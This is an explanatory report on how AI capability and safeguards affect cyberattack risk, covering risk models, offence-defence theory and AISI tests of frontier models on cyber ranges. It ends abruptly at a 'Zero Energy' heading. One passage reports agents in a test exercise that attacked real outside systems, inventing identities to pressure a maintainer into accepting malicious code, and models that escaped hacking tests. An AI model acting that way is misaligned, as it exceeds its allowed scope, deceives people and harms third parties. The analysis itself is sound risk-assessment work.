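# How the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks changes as AI capability and safeguards advance

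## What AI-assisted cyberattack risk is

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an unauthorised intrusion into computer systems, or a disruption of them, in which an AI model does some or all of the work. The term covers both a criminal who has a chatbot draft a fraudulent email and an AI agent that breaks into a company's network by itself. An AI agent is a model that plans and takes many steps, using tools, with little human direction.

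As of December 2026, AI agents can break into hardened test networks without human help, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The companies that develop the strongest models restrict access to these capabilities. OpenAI, for instance, offers a more permissive model to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The risk depends on what the models can do and how well access is restricted, but also on who wants to attack whom and how well the targets defend themselves.

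### How an attack proceeds

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages because an attacker who gets stuck at any stage does not reach the goal. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has four. Broadly, the attacker prepares, enters the network, moves around inside it and does harm.

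During preparation, the attacker learns about the target, looks for weaknesses and assembles tools. This can take months when the target is one chosen organisation. Entry gives the attacker a foothold, often a single account or computer. This is rarely what the attacker came for, so the attacker moves through the network towards the valuable systems, gaining wider access rights and trying not to set off alarms. Finally, the attacker steals documents, redirects payments or shuts down operations. In a ransomware attack, criminals scramble the victim's files and demand money to restore them. Some attacks have fewer stages, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails, which doesn't require moving through a network.

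Attackers usually get in by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration. The NCSC guide also counts misused features and human mistakes as vulnerabilities. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it normally issues a patch, a correction that protects only the machines it is installed on. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so no patch exists. When the guide appeared in 2016, zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, and mostly the more capable and better-funded attackers used them. Once a zero-day becomes public, others build reusable tools around it, sometimes within days, and the flaw then threatens everyone who has not patched. Even skilled attackers tend to try cheap, openly available tools first, because they often work.

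An AI model that can only exploit known flaws, but does so faster than people, threatens organisations that patch late, which far outnumber those that patch promptly. A model that finds zero-days threatens the prompt patchers too.

### Likelihood and severity

Risk in this field means the potential for someone or something to exploit a vulnerability and cause harm. To say whether it has gone up or down, one has to separate how often harm happens from how bad it is. Likelihood has two parts, the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Severity is the loss from each success. Multiplied together they give an average:

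expected yearly loss = attempts × share that succeed × average loss per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sector faces 1,000 attempted attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs £50,000. The expected annual loss is £1 million. If AI doubles the attempts and nothing else changes, the loss doubles too. If defenders also use AI to halve the success rate, the loss stays at £1 million even though the number of attempts has doubled.

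The terms also affect each other. When attacks cost less to run, criminals can afford to target smaller victims, which may lower the average loss per successful attack while raising the total loss.

An average also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from rare, very large events, such as an attack that takes down a payment system or a power grid for weeks. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a £10 billion loss adds £10 million a year to the expected loss, ten times the everyday losses in the example above, but in almost every year no such loss appears in the statistics. If AI raised that chance fivefold, to one in 200, there would still be about a 95% chance of a decade passing without the event. Past losses are therefore a poor guide to this part of the risk, which is one reason people use models and tests.

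### The ways AI can change the risk

Most of the debate is about uplift, which is the improvement in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using AI compared with the next best tools. If a search engine and a free hacking tool would have served the attacker just as well, the uplift is zero.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks into three groups. "Capability uplift" gives more people the skill to mount sophisticated attacks. "Throughput uplift" lets attackers do more and work faster. The third group is new risks from autonomous systems. The paper, from Google DeepMind, draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real attacks.

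Throughput covers both how many attacks each person can run and how fast each attack proceeds, and the two strain defenders differently. More attacks per person means more alarms to investigate and more small victims. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to install a patch or remove an intruder. This hurts a defender with a slow approval process even if it has plenty of staff and the number of attacks stays the same.

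AI could also make possible attacks that nobody could mount before because there were too few experts. According to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. No team of human researchers works at that rate. Software makers can use the same findings to fix the vulnerabilities.

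AI agents can also attack without a malicious user. In August 2026 AISI disclosed an incident in an exercise that covered seven models and 122 runs. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it against real people and systems outside the exercise. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes AISI's account of the worst case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had been given a hacking task, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary office work. OpenAI and Anthropic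 had already disclosed their own incidents in which models got out of hacking tests. Vetting customers does little to prevent such incidents, because the operator is honest.

The Rodriguez paper judged greater speed and scale to be the dominant effect, but it tested an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which solved only 12 of 50 challenges. Models have since become far stronger, yet the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still holds a similar view. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it.

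### Who attacks, and what AI adds for them

Criminals want money and pick victims by expected profit, so they are sensitive to the cost of each attempt. States want intelligence, economic advantage or the ability to disrupt an adversary, and they can spend years on one target. Hostile states accounted for three-quarters of the attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure (such as hospitals, electricity, water and finance) over the year to June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Novices have little skill, and their motive may be curiosity, a grudge or a cause. Insiders, who already have legitimate access, can belong to any of these groups.

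Uplift differs between attackers because they lack different things. Rodriguez and colleagues break the difficulty of each attack stage into time, effort, knowledge and the ability to repeat the attack at scale. Novices lack knowledge. Finding a zero-day can take specialists months, and for most of history that alone kept amateurs out. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that this barrier is dropping quickly, partly because a chatbot can talk a non-technical user through setting up the agent that does the work. A novice still has to choose a target, turn access into something of value and avoid arrest, and a model that can write code solves only part of that.

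Professional criminals have the knowledge they need, or can buy it, but are short of labour. An agent supplies that labour, so the number of victims rises more or less in proportion. A state's intelligence service already employs people who find zero-days. A model as good as those people adds capacity but no new skill, so its uplift may look small on a test of skill. It may still make attacks considerably more severe, since a modest improvement for an attacker who can reach a power grid could do more damage than a large improvement for thousands of amateurs.

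### Safeguards, hosted models and open-weight models

Safeguards are the measures developers take to limit misuse. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they use filters to screen requests and answers. They also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, ban offenders, and set rules about who may use which functions. Tiered access gives vetted users functions that the public does not get. It exists because security testers and intruders often make the same requests, so a model that refuses intruders will also refuse testers. Axios reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates before OpenAI released its more permissive model.

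Some developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of capability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI classifies a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met this threshold. It had classified earlier models as "High", one level below.

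Nearly all of these measures require the developer to control access to the model. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to the developer or a partner, who can monitor its use and cut off access. Anyone can download, run and change the files of an open-weight model. Its developer can train it to refuse requests, but users can undo that training, and nobody can recall the copies. Capabilities that appear first in hosted models reach open-weight ones later, which gives defenders some warning. In July 2026, AISI estimated this gap at four to five months on one set of narrow hacking tasks.

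### Why capability is not the same as risk

A model's ability to break into a network is only one input to the risk, so the results of AISI's December test don't measure that risk directly. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that no human defenders watched the network, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended, and nobody measured how much the models would help a human attacker. However, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent might have produced stronger results.

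Another reason for the gap is that an attacker must get through a chain of stages. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of getting through each of three stages and a 10% chance at the fourth. The whole attack succeeds about 7% of the time. A model that makes success at one of the easy stages certain raises that to 8%, while a model that raises the chance at the hard stage from 10% to 50% raises it to 36%. Rodriguez and colleagues call the hard stage a bottleneck and recommend that testers concentrate on it, because a high score on a stage that never held attackers back is weak evidence of how many attacks will follow.

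Defenders can use the same capability. Over two weeks, AISI had models search a copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and the models found several real ones, which staff fixed. Each fix leaves slightly less for an intruder using the same model to exploit.

So no single kind of evidence measures the whole risk, and each misses a different part. The table below refers to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defence safely.

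| Kind of evidence | What it can measure | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk models | How attempts, success rates and losses combine under stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold |
| Capability tests | What a model can do on set tasks or in a cyber range | Whether anyone would use it that way; usually also live defenders and working safeguards |
| Trials with people | Uplift on a given task, against a group without AI | The motives and persistence of real attackers |
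| Misuse records | Cases in which attackers did use AI | Attacks that nobody detected, and what would have happened without AI |
| Attack statistics | Numbers of attacks, their speed, reported losses | AI's share in any change |
| Safeguard tests | How much effort it takes to defeat a protection | Attackers who switch to another model |
| Defensive use | Vulnerabilities found and fixed | Whether attackers would have found them |
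| Official forecasts | Expert judgement, sometimes with secret intelligence behind it | Reasoning that outsiders can check |

The results of capability tests go out of date fastest. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help. TechInformed's summary of the report mentions agents that lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors. Ten months later, the AISI result had superseded that finding, at least for networks without human defenders.

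Attack statistics go out of date more slowly but lack data on some of the worst losses. The UK government's yearly survey of businesses relies on self-reporting, and the technical report to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2024* (2024) warns that firms may give answers that make them look good. Even perfect counts would not show how much of the change in attacks was due to AI. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and states actively use AI in their operations, but left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Settling that would require knowing how many of those attacks would have happened, and succeeded, without AI.

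## Models of how capability and safeguards combine into risk

Nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without AI, so researchers estimate them with models. In some models, they look for the stage of an attack that AI would make much easier. In others, they multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes, the success rate and the damage per successful attack. Researchers also use offence-defence theory, from military studies, to assess whether attackers or defenders gain when both grow stronger.

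### The search for the expensive stage

In the Google DeepMind framework, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that sophisticated attacks have been rare because some of their stages are expensive, and that AI adds most risk where it makes one of those stages cheap. The framework tracks the cost of carrying out a basket of typical attacks, an idea borrowed from the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

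They filled the basket using Google's records of attempted AI misuse and of other cyber incidents, public reports, and advice from specialists. They kept attack types that are common, do serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. This left seven archetypes, including phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access), malicious software and zero-day attacks. They then examined each archetype stage by stage to find the bottlenecks. Testers write challenges for those bottlenecks and combine a model's results into a "cost differential score", which can give more weight to common or critical attacks.

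Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. These scores are out of date as a measure of AI capability, but they show why it helps to test each stage of an attack separately, since a single score for hacking ability would have hidden the difference. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that testers had concentrated on exploits and neglected AI's potential to help intruders hide and keep their access.

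In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models on hacking tasks, applies similar reasoning to defenders' plans. It argues that most organisations depend on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees may be poorly defended, but it rarely faces an expert intruder because the experts have more valuable targets. If AI greatly reduces the expert labour an attack needs, the company loses that protection. This can happen even if a person still directs the operation, as long as AI speeds up the steps that used to wait for a specialist.

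The framework does not estimate how many more people would attack if a stage became cheaper, or how much damage they would do, so it cannot show how much a fall in cost would raise risk. Its evidence on misuse also depends on what Google can see. The company's analysts identified state-backed groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, but they have a much poorer view of someone running an open-weight model on a private machine. Once AI clears one bottleneck, another stage becomes the hardest, so the analysis needs regular updating.

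### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and loss

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on the whole chain comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the organisation SaferAI. They use the loss formula from the previous section, with attempts split in two:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

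The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), puts more weight on the likelihood of each step and less on its cost than the DeepMind framework does.

Murray and colleagues apply the formula to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They take the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 categories. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is a product:

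P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n−1)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the chance of completing a step for an attacker who has completed the one before.

The first set of inputs is a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, and it draws on figures from police, government agencies and security companies. The second set estimates how each number would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities.

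No data connect a benchmark score to the number of successful break-ins, so this part relies on judgement. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their reasons and then estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, a full round could require 50 such estimates from each expert. That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so for those the researchers had a language model play five invented experts.

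A Monte Carlo simulation turns the estimates into a range of losses. The program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. Repeating this many times shows how widely the loss could vary. Each draw uses only one expert's ranges because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too, and mixing experts would make extreme results look rarer.

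With the AI models of autumn 2025, the estimated loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The estimated loss was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has advanced so much since autumn 2025 that the hypothetical model is probably the better guide to December 2026. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, and neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more. This is evidence against the view that AI mostly brings in novices or mostly multiplies the attacks of existing attackers.

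The sizes of the increases are much less reliable, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the ransomware scenario, which had estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts alone, so their totals may be far too low.

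The estimated expected loss was lower with AI in two scenarios: espionage by top-level state operations and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' stated reason was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average regardless of any effect from AI. These two results therefore look more like a fault in the estimates than a real effect of AI.

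The model treats each step of an attack as either succeeding or failing and allows only one route through the attack. This makes attackers look weaker than they are, because a real intruder can try another route when one fails. The model also assumes that defenders don't respond to AI, which makes attackers look stronger than they are. Its baseline is unreliable because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. For a type of attack that has never happened, the baseline is zero, so the estimated risk stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

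*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why risk is harder to model for AI than in other safety-critical industries. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate a probability for each, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI system. The usual method in cybersecurity, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), splits risk into the frequency of threats, vulnerability to them and the size of the loss, but its designers had in mind human attackers, whose abilities change slowly. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is.

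Murray and colleagues also leave out safeguards. They assume attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, because in 2025 determined people could get round the protections or use an open-weight model. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, and expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

### A worked example with safeguards included

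The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the factors interact. The example assumes that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and that each attempt must get through four independent stages. These are preparation, entry, movement inside the network and the final harm, with success rates of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The expected number of successes a year is therefore 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 32. In the table, the two improvements in attackers' success rates are alternatives, each applied to this baseline. From the safeguards onwards, each row builds on the row above.

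| Situation | Attempts | Preparation | Entry | Movement (average) | Harm | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 32 |
| AI improves preparation | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 38.4 |
| AI improves movement | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 96 |
| Safeguards withhold the movement gain from 90% of attempts | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 38.4 |
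| Attempts double | 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 76.8 |
| Open-weight models give the gain to half of those denied it | 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 134.4 |
| Defenders halve the entry rate | 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 67.2 |

Making preparation almost perfect adds only 6.4 successes, while tripling the rate at the bottleneck, movement, triples the total.

With safeguards in place, the 900 attempts without the gain produce 28.8 successes and the 100 with it produce 9.6, for a total of 38.4. The safeguards cut the extra successes from 64 to 6.4 but don't affect the original 32, which never depended on AI. An access factor should therefore multiply only the uplift. The total happens to equal the one for better preparation, so someone who counted only successful attacks could not distinguish a slightly useful model from a very useful one behind good safeguards. With the very useful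 model, however, a failure of the safeguards would raise the total to 96.

The number of attempted attacks might double because AI handles routine work, such as writing and translating messages, that a developer has no good reason to refuse. There would then be twice as many victims, even if safeguards on movement through a network worked as well as before and each attempt was no more likely to succeed.

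Half of the 1,800 attempts that had lacked the gain then get it from open-weight models, so 55% of all attempts now have it. The safeguards on hosted models still work, but attackers no longer need those models. How soon this happens depends on the warning time, which is the delay before open-weight models catch up.

If defenders halve the entry rate, for instance by installing patches sooner, the total also halves, to 67.2. Faster patching hinders every attacker, whether or not they use AI and whichever model they use. But the total is still more than double the starting figure of 32. To get back to that figure, defenders would have to cut the entry rate from 0.5 to about 0.12.

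The least realistic assumption in this arithmetic is that its factors are independent. A better AI model usually improves at several stages at once. If AI raised each of the four baseline rates by only a fifth, successes would go from 32 to 66. Attackers who get past safeguards are also probably more persistent and more skilled than average, so blocking 90% of attempts may prevent less than 90% of the extra harm, unless those attackers are so skilled that AI adds little for them.

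### Losses and the rare large event

Suppose each success costs £50,000. The expected yearly loss is then £1.6 million in the first row of the table and £3.36 million in the last. If one success in 10,000 also leads to a disaster that costs a further £1 billion, the average loss per success rises from £50,000 to £150,000, and the two totals become £4.8 million and about £10.1 million.

The yearly chance of a disaster has risen from 0.32% to 0.67%, which is still too low for the change to be visible in past losses. If AI also tripled the chance that a successful attack becomes a disaster, the expected loss would reach about £23.5 million with no additional successful attacks.

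Expert estimates handle the risk of extreme losses badly. Murray and colleagues asked experts how uncertain they were about average values, and they acknowledge that people find it hard to picture the extremes. They recommend modelling very large losses separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed some amount.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, models the risk from worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next. Its model separates what attackers can do, what they are willing to do, and the damage that would follow. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. Under that assumption, the median estimate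 of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These answers assume that a capability is widely available, so they are not forecasts for 2026. With worms, attackers' willingness may matter as much as their skill, because a worm is hard to target and many criminals and states would not want one that might spread to their own country.

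### When attackers and defenders both invest more

In the worked example, defenders act once and attackers don't respond. Offence-defence theory covers longer contests, in which each side responds to the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "balance" to mean several things, including relative cost and the extent of damage, and argues that the useful question is how AI will shift the balance.

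Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their investment. They argue that the ratio of attack spending to the defence spending it can overcome changes with the amounts invested. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because attackers can go round it, but doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. A common view had treated the ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million overcomes $2 million.

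Their model of software works the same way. A system contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. Each side finds a random set, and a flaw is a zero-day for the attacker only if the defender has missed it:

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Here min(N, A) is the smaller of the two numbers, since nobody can find more flaws than exist, and the rest of the formula is the share of flaws the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side can find two, the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days. That number peaks at 2.5 when each side can find five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws remain that only one side knows. Once the defender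 has found all ten, the attacker has no zero-days, even if it puts in more effort than the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding vulnerabilities as equivalent to more investment, so they expect automation to help attackers for a while and perhaps defenders in the long run. They expect the same pattern elsewhere under certain conditions. Defenders must be able to hold any point they fully cover, and to cover every point with enough investment. Until they do, attackers must be able to profit from the gaps. An attack that fails at every point must also fail overall. Missile defence probably doesn't qualify, because a ship cannot fill the whole sky with interceptors. They leave phishing for later work, and it is a doubtful fit because there is no obvious finite set of human mistakes that defenders could eliminate.

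Irregular is more pessimistic about AI in particular, because attackers can choose the weakest point while defenders must protect every point. This describes the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve before defenders have covered most of the gaps. The two views conflict only on whether defenders can ever get past that part, and Irregular itself holds that structural improvements build on one another and make each further attempted attack less rewarding.

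The simple formula assumes that discoveries are proportional to effort and that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed both assumptions and found that the pattern still held. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws whoever runs them, defenders do better than the formula suggests. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders rarely find the flaws attackers already know about, so their searches achieve little and more effort on both sides would strongly favour attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this argument when investment is low, but it cannot hold if defenders find nearly every flaw.

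Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that a flaw stops counting as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, machines stay exposed until they are patched, so attackers could continue to break in even if AI brought the number of zero-days close to zero. The second is that companies invest in defence, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the result matters only if they do. Leading technology companies can be expected to invest, but organisations further behind may not, which would leave them with almost no defence against attackers who are investing more.

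The formula also starts with a limited stock of flaws and adds no new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe recognise that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a queue, in which vulnerabilities arrive and wait until somebody patches or exploits them. When AI makes all of this four times faster, the typical length of the queue doesn't change, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If everyone except the defenders has AI, exploits rise to 13.23.

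The fourfold increase comes from assuming that vulnerabilities arrive four times as fast, so it does not by itself refute Garfinkel and Dafoe. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stays at about 41% after the speed-up, compared with 66% when defenders have no AI. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AI finds existing flaws sooner or causes people to produce new ones. Finding existing flaws depletes the supply, but the supply never runs out if AI-written code adds vulnerabilities as fast as AI finds them.

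*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds attackers who attract other attackers, as happens when news of a flaw spreads. In its main model, the expected number of exploits per vulnerability stays finite only if the crowd of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than they patch them, after allowing for the work that new flaws bring. In the paper's example, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, against 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for patching, and a vulnerability is exploited 34 times on average. When the abilities of both sides double, the patching rate rises to 1.20, but discovery rises only to 0.50, below the crowd's new growth rate of 0.55, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

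The average is infinite because a few flaws that stay open for a very long time dominate it, not because every flaw attracts endless attacks. Real networks contain a finite number of machines, and the average is finite in the paper's alternative model, where interest in an old flaw fades.

In this example, whether equal progress on both sides is disastrous or beneficial also depends on which activities AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues doubled the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which each one carries out an exploit and leaves. Doubling that rate too, in the same formula, gives about 6.6 exploits per vulnerability, well below the original 34.

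They also find that a defender who divides a fixed capacity between finding flaws and fixing them suffers the fewest exploits when both proceed at the same speed, again after allowing for the work that new flaws bring. This holds however the crowd behaves, as long as its behaviour does not affect how long a flaw stays open. An organisation that buys an AI tool to find vulnerabilities but leaves the same few people to install the patches may gain very little from it.

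## Tests of AI models on hacking tasks and simulated networks

Every risk model in the previous section depends on an estimate of what AI can do at each stage of an attack. Much of the public evidence comes from AISI, which has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It uses short, self-contained tasks to measure how fast models improve, and simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry an attack through many steps. It usually switches off the developers' filters to measure what a model can do rather than what the public can get it to do.

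### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It is more informative than the share of tasks solved, which is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how the institute estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small test system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran each model on all the tasks. Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer, so AISI can estimate the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic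 model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

A 50% threshold would give longer horizons, but an attacker who has to get through several stages needs to be reliable at each one. A five-stage attack succeeds about 33% of the time if each stage has an 80% chance of success, and about 3% of the time if each has a 50% chance.

To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

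horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t / doubling time)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. Over a year, doubling every eight months would multiply a 16-minute horizon by 2.8, to 45 minutes, while doubling every 4.7 months would multiply it by 5.9, to 94 minutes.

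Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because even its longest tasks were too short to show at what length the models would start to fail. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit on how much text it could process.

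That limit is 2.5 million tokens per task, where a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without it, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit also leads to underestimates of what models can do. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and expects that performance would improve further with more. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so a fixed one probably underestimates their ability more than that of older models, and the true doubling time may be shorter than 4.7 months. In later work on computing budgets, AISI found that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

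Other errors could bias the estimates in either direction. The experts may have misjudged how long the untimed tasks take people, and AISI has few human timings for the six longest tasks. The trend is also based on few models, although the pre-Mythos doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software engineering tasks. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. This is close to AISI's own estimate for hacking tasks, which makes it less likely that AISI's estimate merely reflects the tasks it chose. However, software engineering is a broader skill than hacking, and METR, like AISI, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. If human time is a poor guide to what is hard for AI, both estimates are less reliable.

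### The first cyber ranges

The model is told where to look in a narrow task, but in a range, or simulated network, it has to plan a route through the whole network, keep track of what it has learned and recover when something fails. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI's first published ranges were "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them.

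In early 2026, AISI reported tests of seven models on the two ranges. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete either range, finishing The Last Ones in April.

| Model | The Last Ones, complete solves | Cooling Tower, complete solves |
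| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first published result | 2 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, result published in May | 3 of 10 | None |

Published figures for Mythos Preview differ mainly because AISI tested two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its development. gentic.news compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier checkpoint and reported that the two matched. In ten attempts each, GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones, a simulated network, twice and Mythos Preview solved it three times. On expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The later checkpoint solved The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI points out that people who argued about whether Mythos was special were therefore sometimes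 talking about different versions of the model.

Chance also affects results when there are only ten attempts. GPT-5.5's change from two solves to three is no evidence of improvement. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six would be weak evidence by itself, because two equally good checkpoints could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later checkpoint's three solves of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. Figures can also differ because testers allowed different numbers of tokens, or because one source reports complete solves and another reports the average number of steps.

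Nobody was defending the networks, according to AISI's paper on the ranges, as quoted in dgavey's Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Security software recorded alerts but did not block anything, and AISI did not deduct points for setting off alarms. A model that completes an attack but sets off alarms may be less dangerous than one that gets only half as far undetected. AISI therefore could not determine in April whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

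### Zero Energy

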